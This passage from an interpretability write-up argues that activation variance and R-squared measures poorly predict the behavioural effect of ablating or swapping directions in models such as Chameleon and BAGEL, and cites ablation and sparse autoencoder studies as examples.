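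Accuracy is also an awkward output variable here. The navigation task asks whether a series of steps leads back to the start, so guessing "yes" or "no" would be right about half the time. Chameleon's accuracy fell from 42% to 14%, which is too far below chance for lost spatial information alone to explain. The edit must also have led to systematically wrong answers or invalid responses.

A generalised R-squared computed over both tasks would mostly reflect the difference between the tasks, so it should use navigation questions alone, with the position along the axis as the readout and the logit difference between "yes" and "no" as the output. The per-question files that Zhang and colleagues released record whether the answer was correct, which is not enough for this calculation.

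Even the right recordings might not reveal the effect of removing an axis. Removal sets the position along the axis to zero, which also removes any part that is the same for every prompt. That constant part has no variance, so an observed share can't detect it, although removing it may change every answer. In BAGEL's image-generation path, the axis accounted for 47% to 58% of the activations' squared length at layers 21 to 26, but only 0.4% to 3.2% after subtracting the average activations.

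### High variance with little effect, and the reverse

The axis in Chameleon is also a small component with a large effect. At layer 5 it accounted for only 0.14% of the activations' squared length after centring. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), collects further cases in which activation variance does not match behavioural effect.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary by averaging how strongly the activations affect the probability of producing that token, now or later in the text. They then split the vector for a concept into a sparse combination of these directions and a remainder. With 16 directions, the sparse combination captured a median of 6% to 7% of the concept vectors' variance. In a task where the model had to name a member of a category, swapping the sparse combination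 for that of another concept brought the other concept into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their influence on the output, so a large effect is not surprising, but the small share of the variance it required is striking. Shi and colleagues note that the models were proprietary and report finding no independent replication.

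Braun and colleagues found the reverse case at one layer, where the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output under resample ablation, except at the first position of the text. A standard SAE, trained to reconstruct the activations, used 593 of its features for this direction, while an SAE trained end to end to preserve the network's output used 2.

A generalised R-squared between each component and the output doesn't depend on the component's size, so it would avoid one error in these cases. To compute it, the researchers would have to record, for every prompt, each component's value and one output, such as the log-odds of naming one concept rather than another.

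But it could not have detected the difference between 59% and 5%. If the concept determines both the sparse part and the remainder, and can be identified from either one alone, then both parts predict the output equally well. Their observed shares would be the same, like those of Z and its copy D in the toy network, and only the swap shows which part changes the answer.
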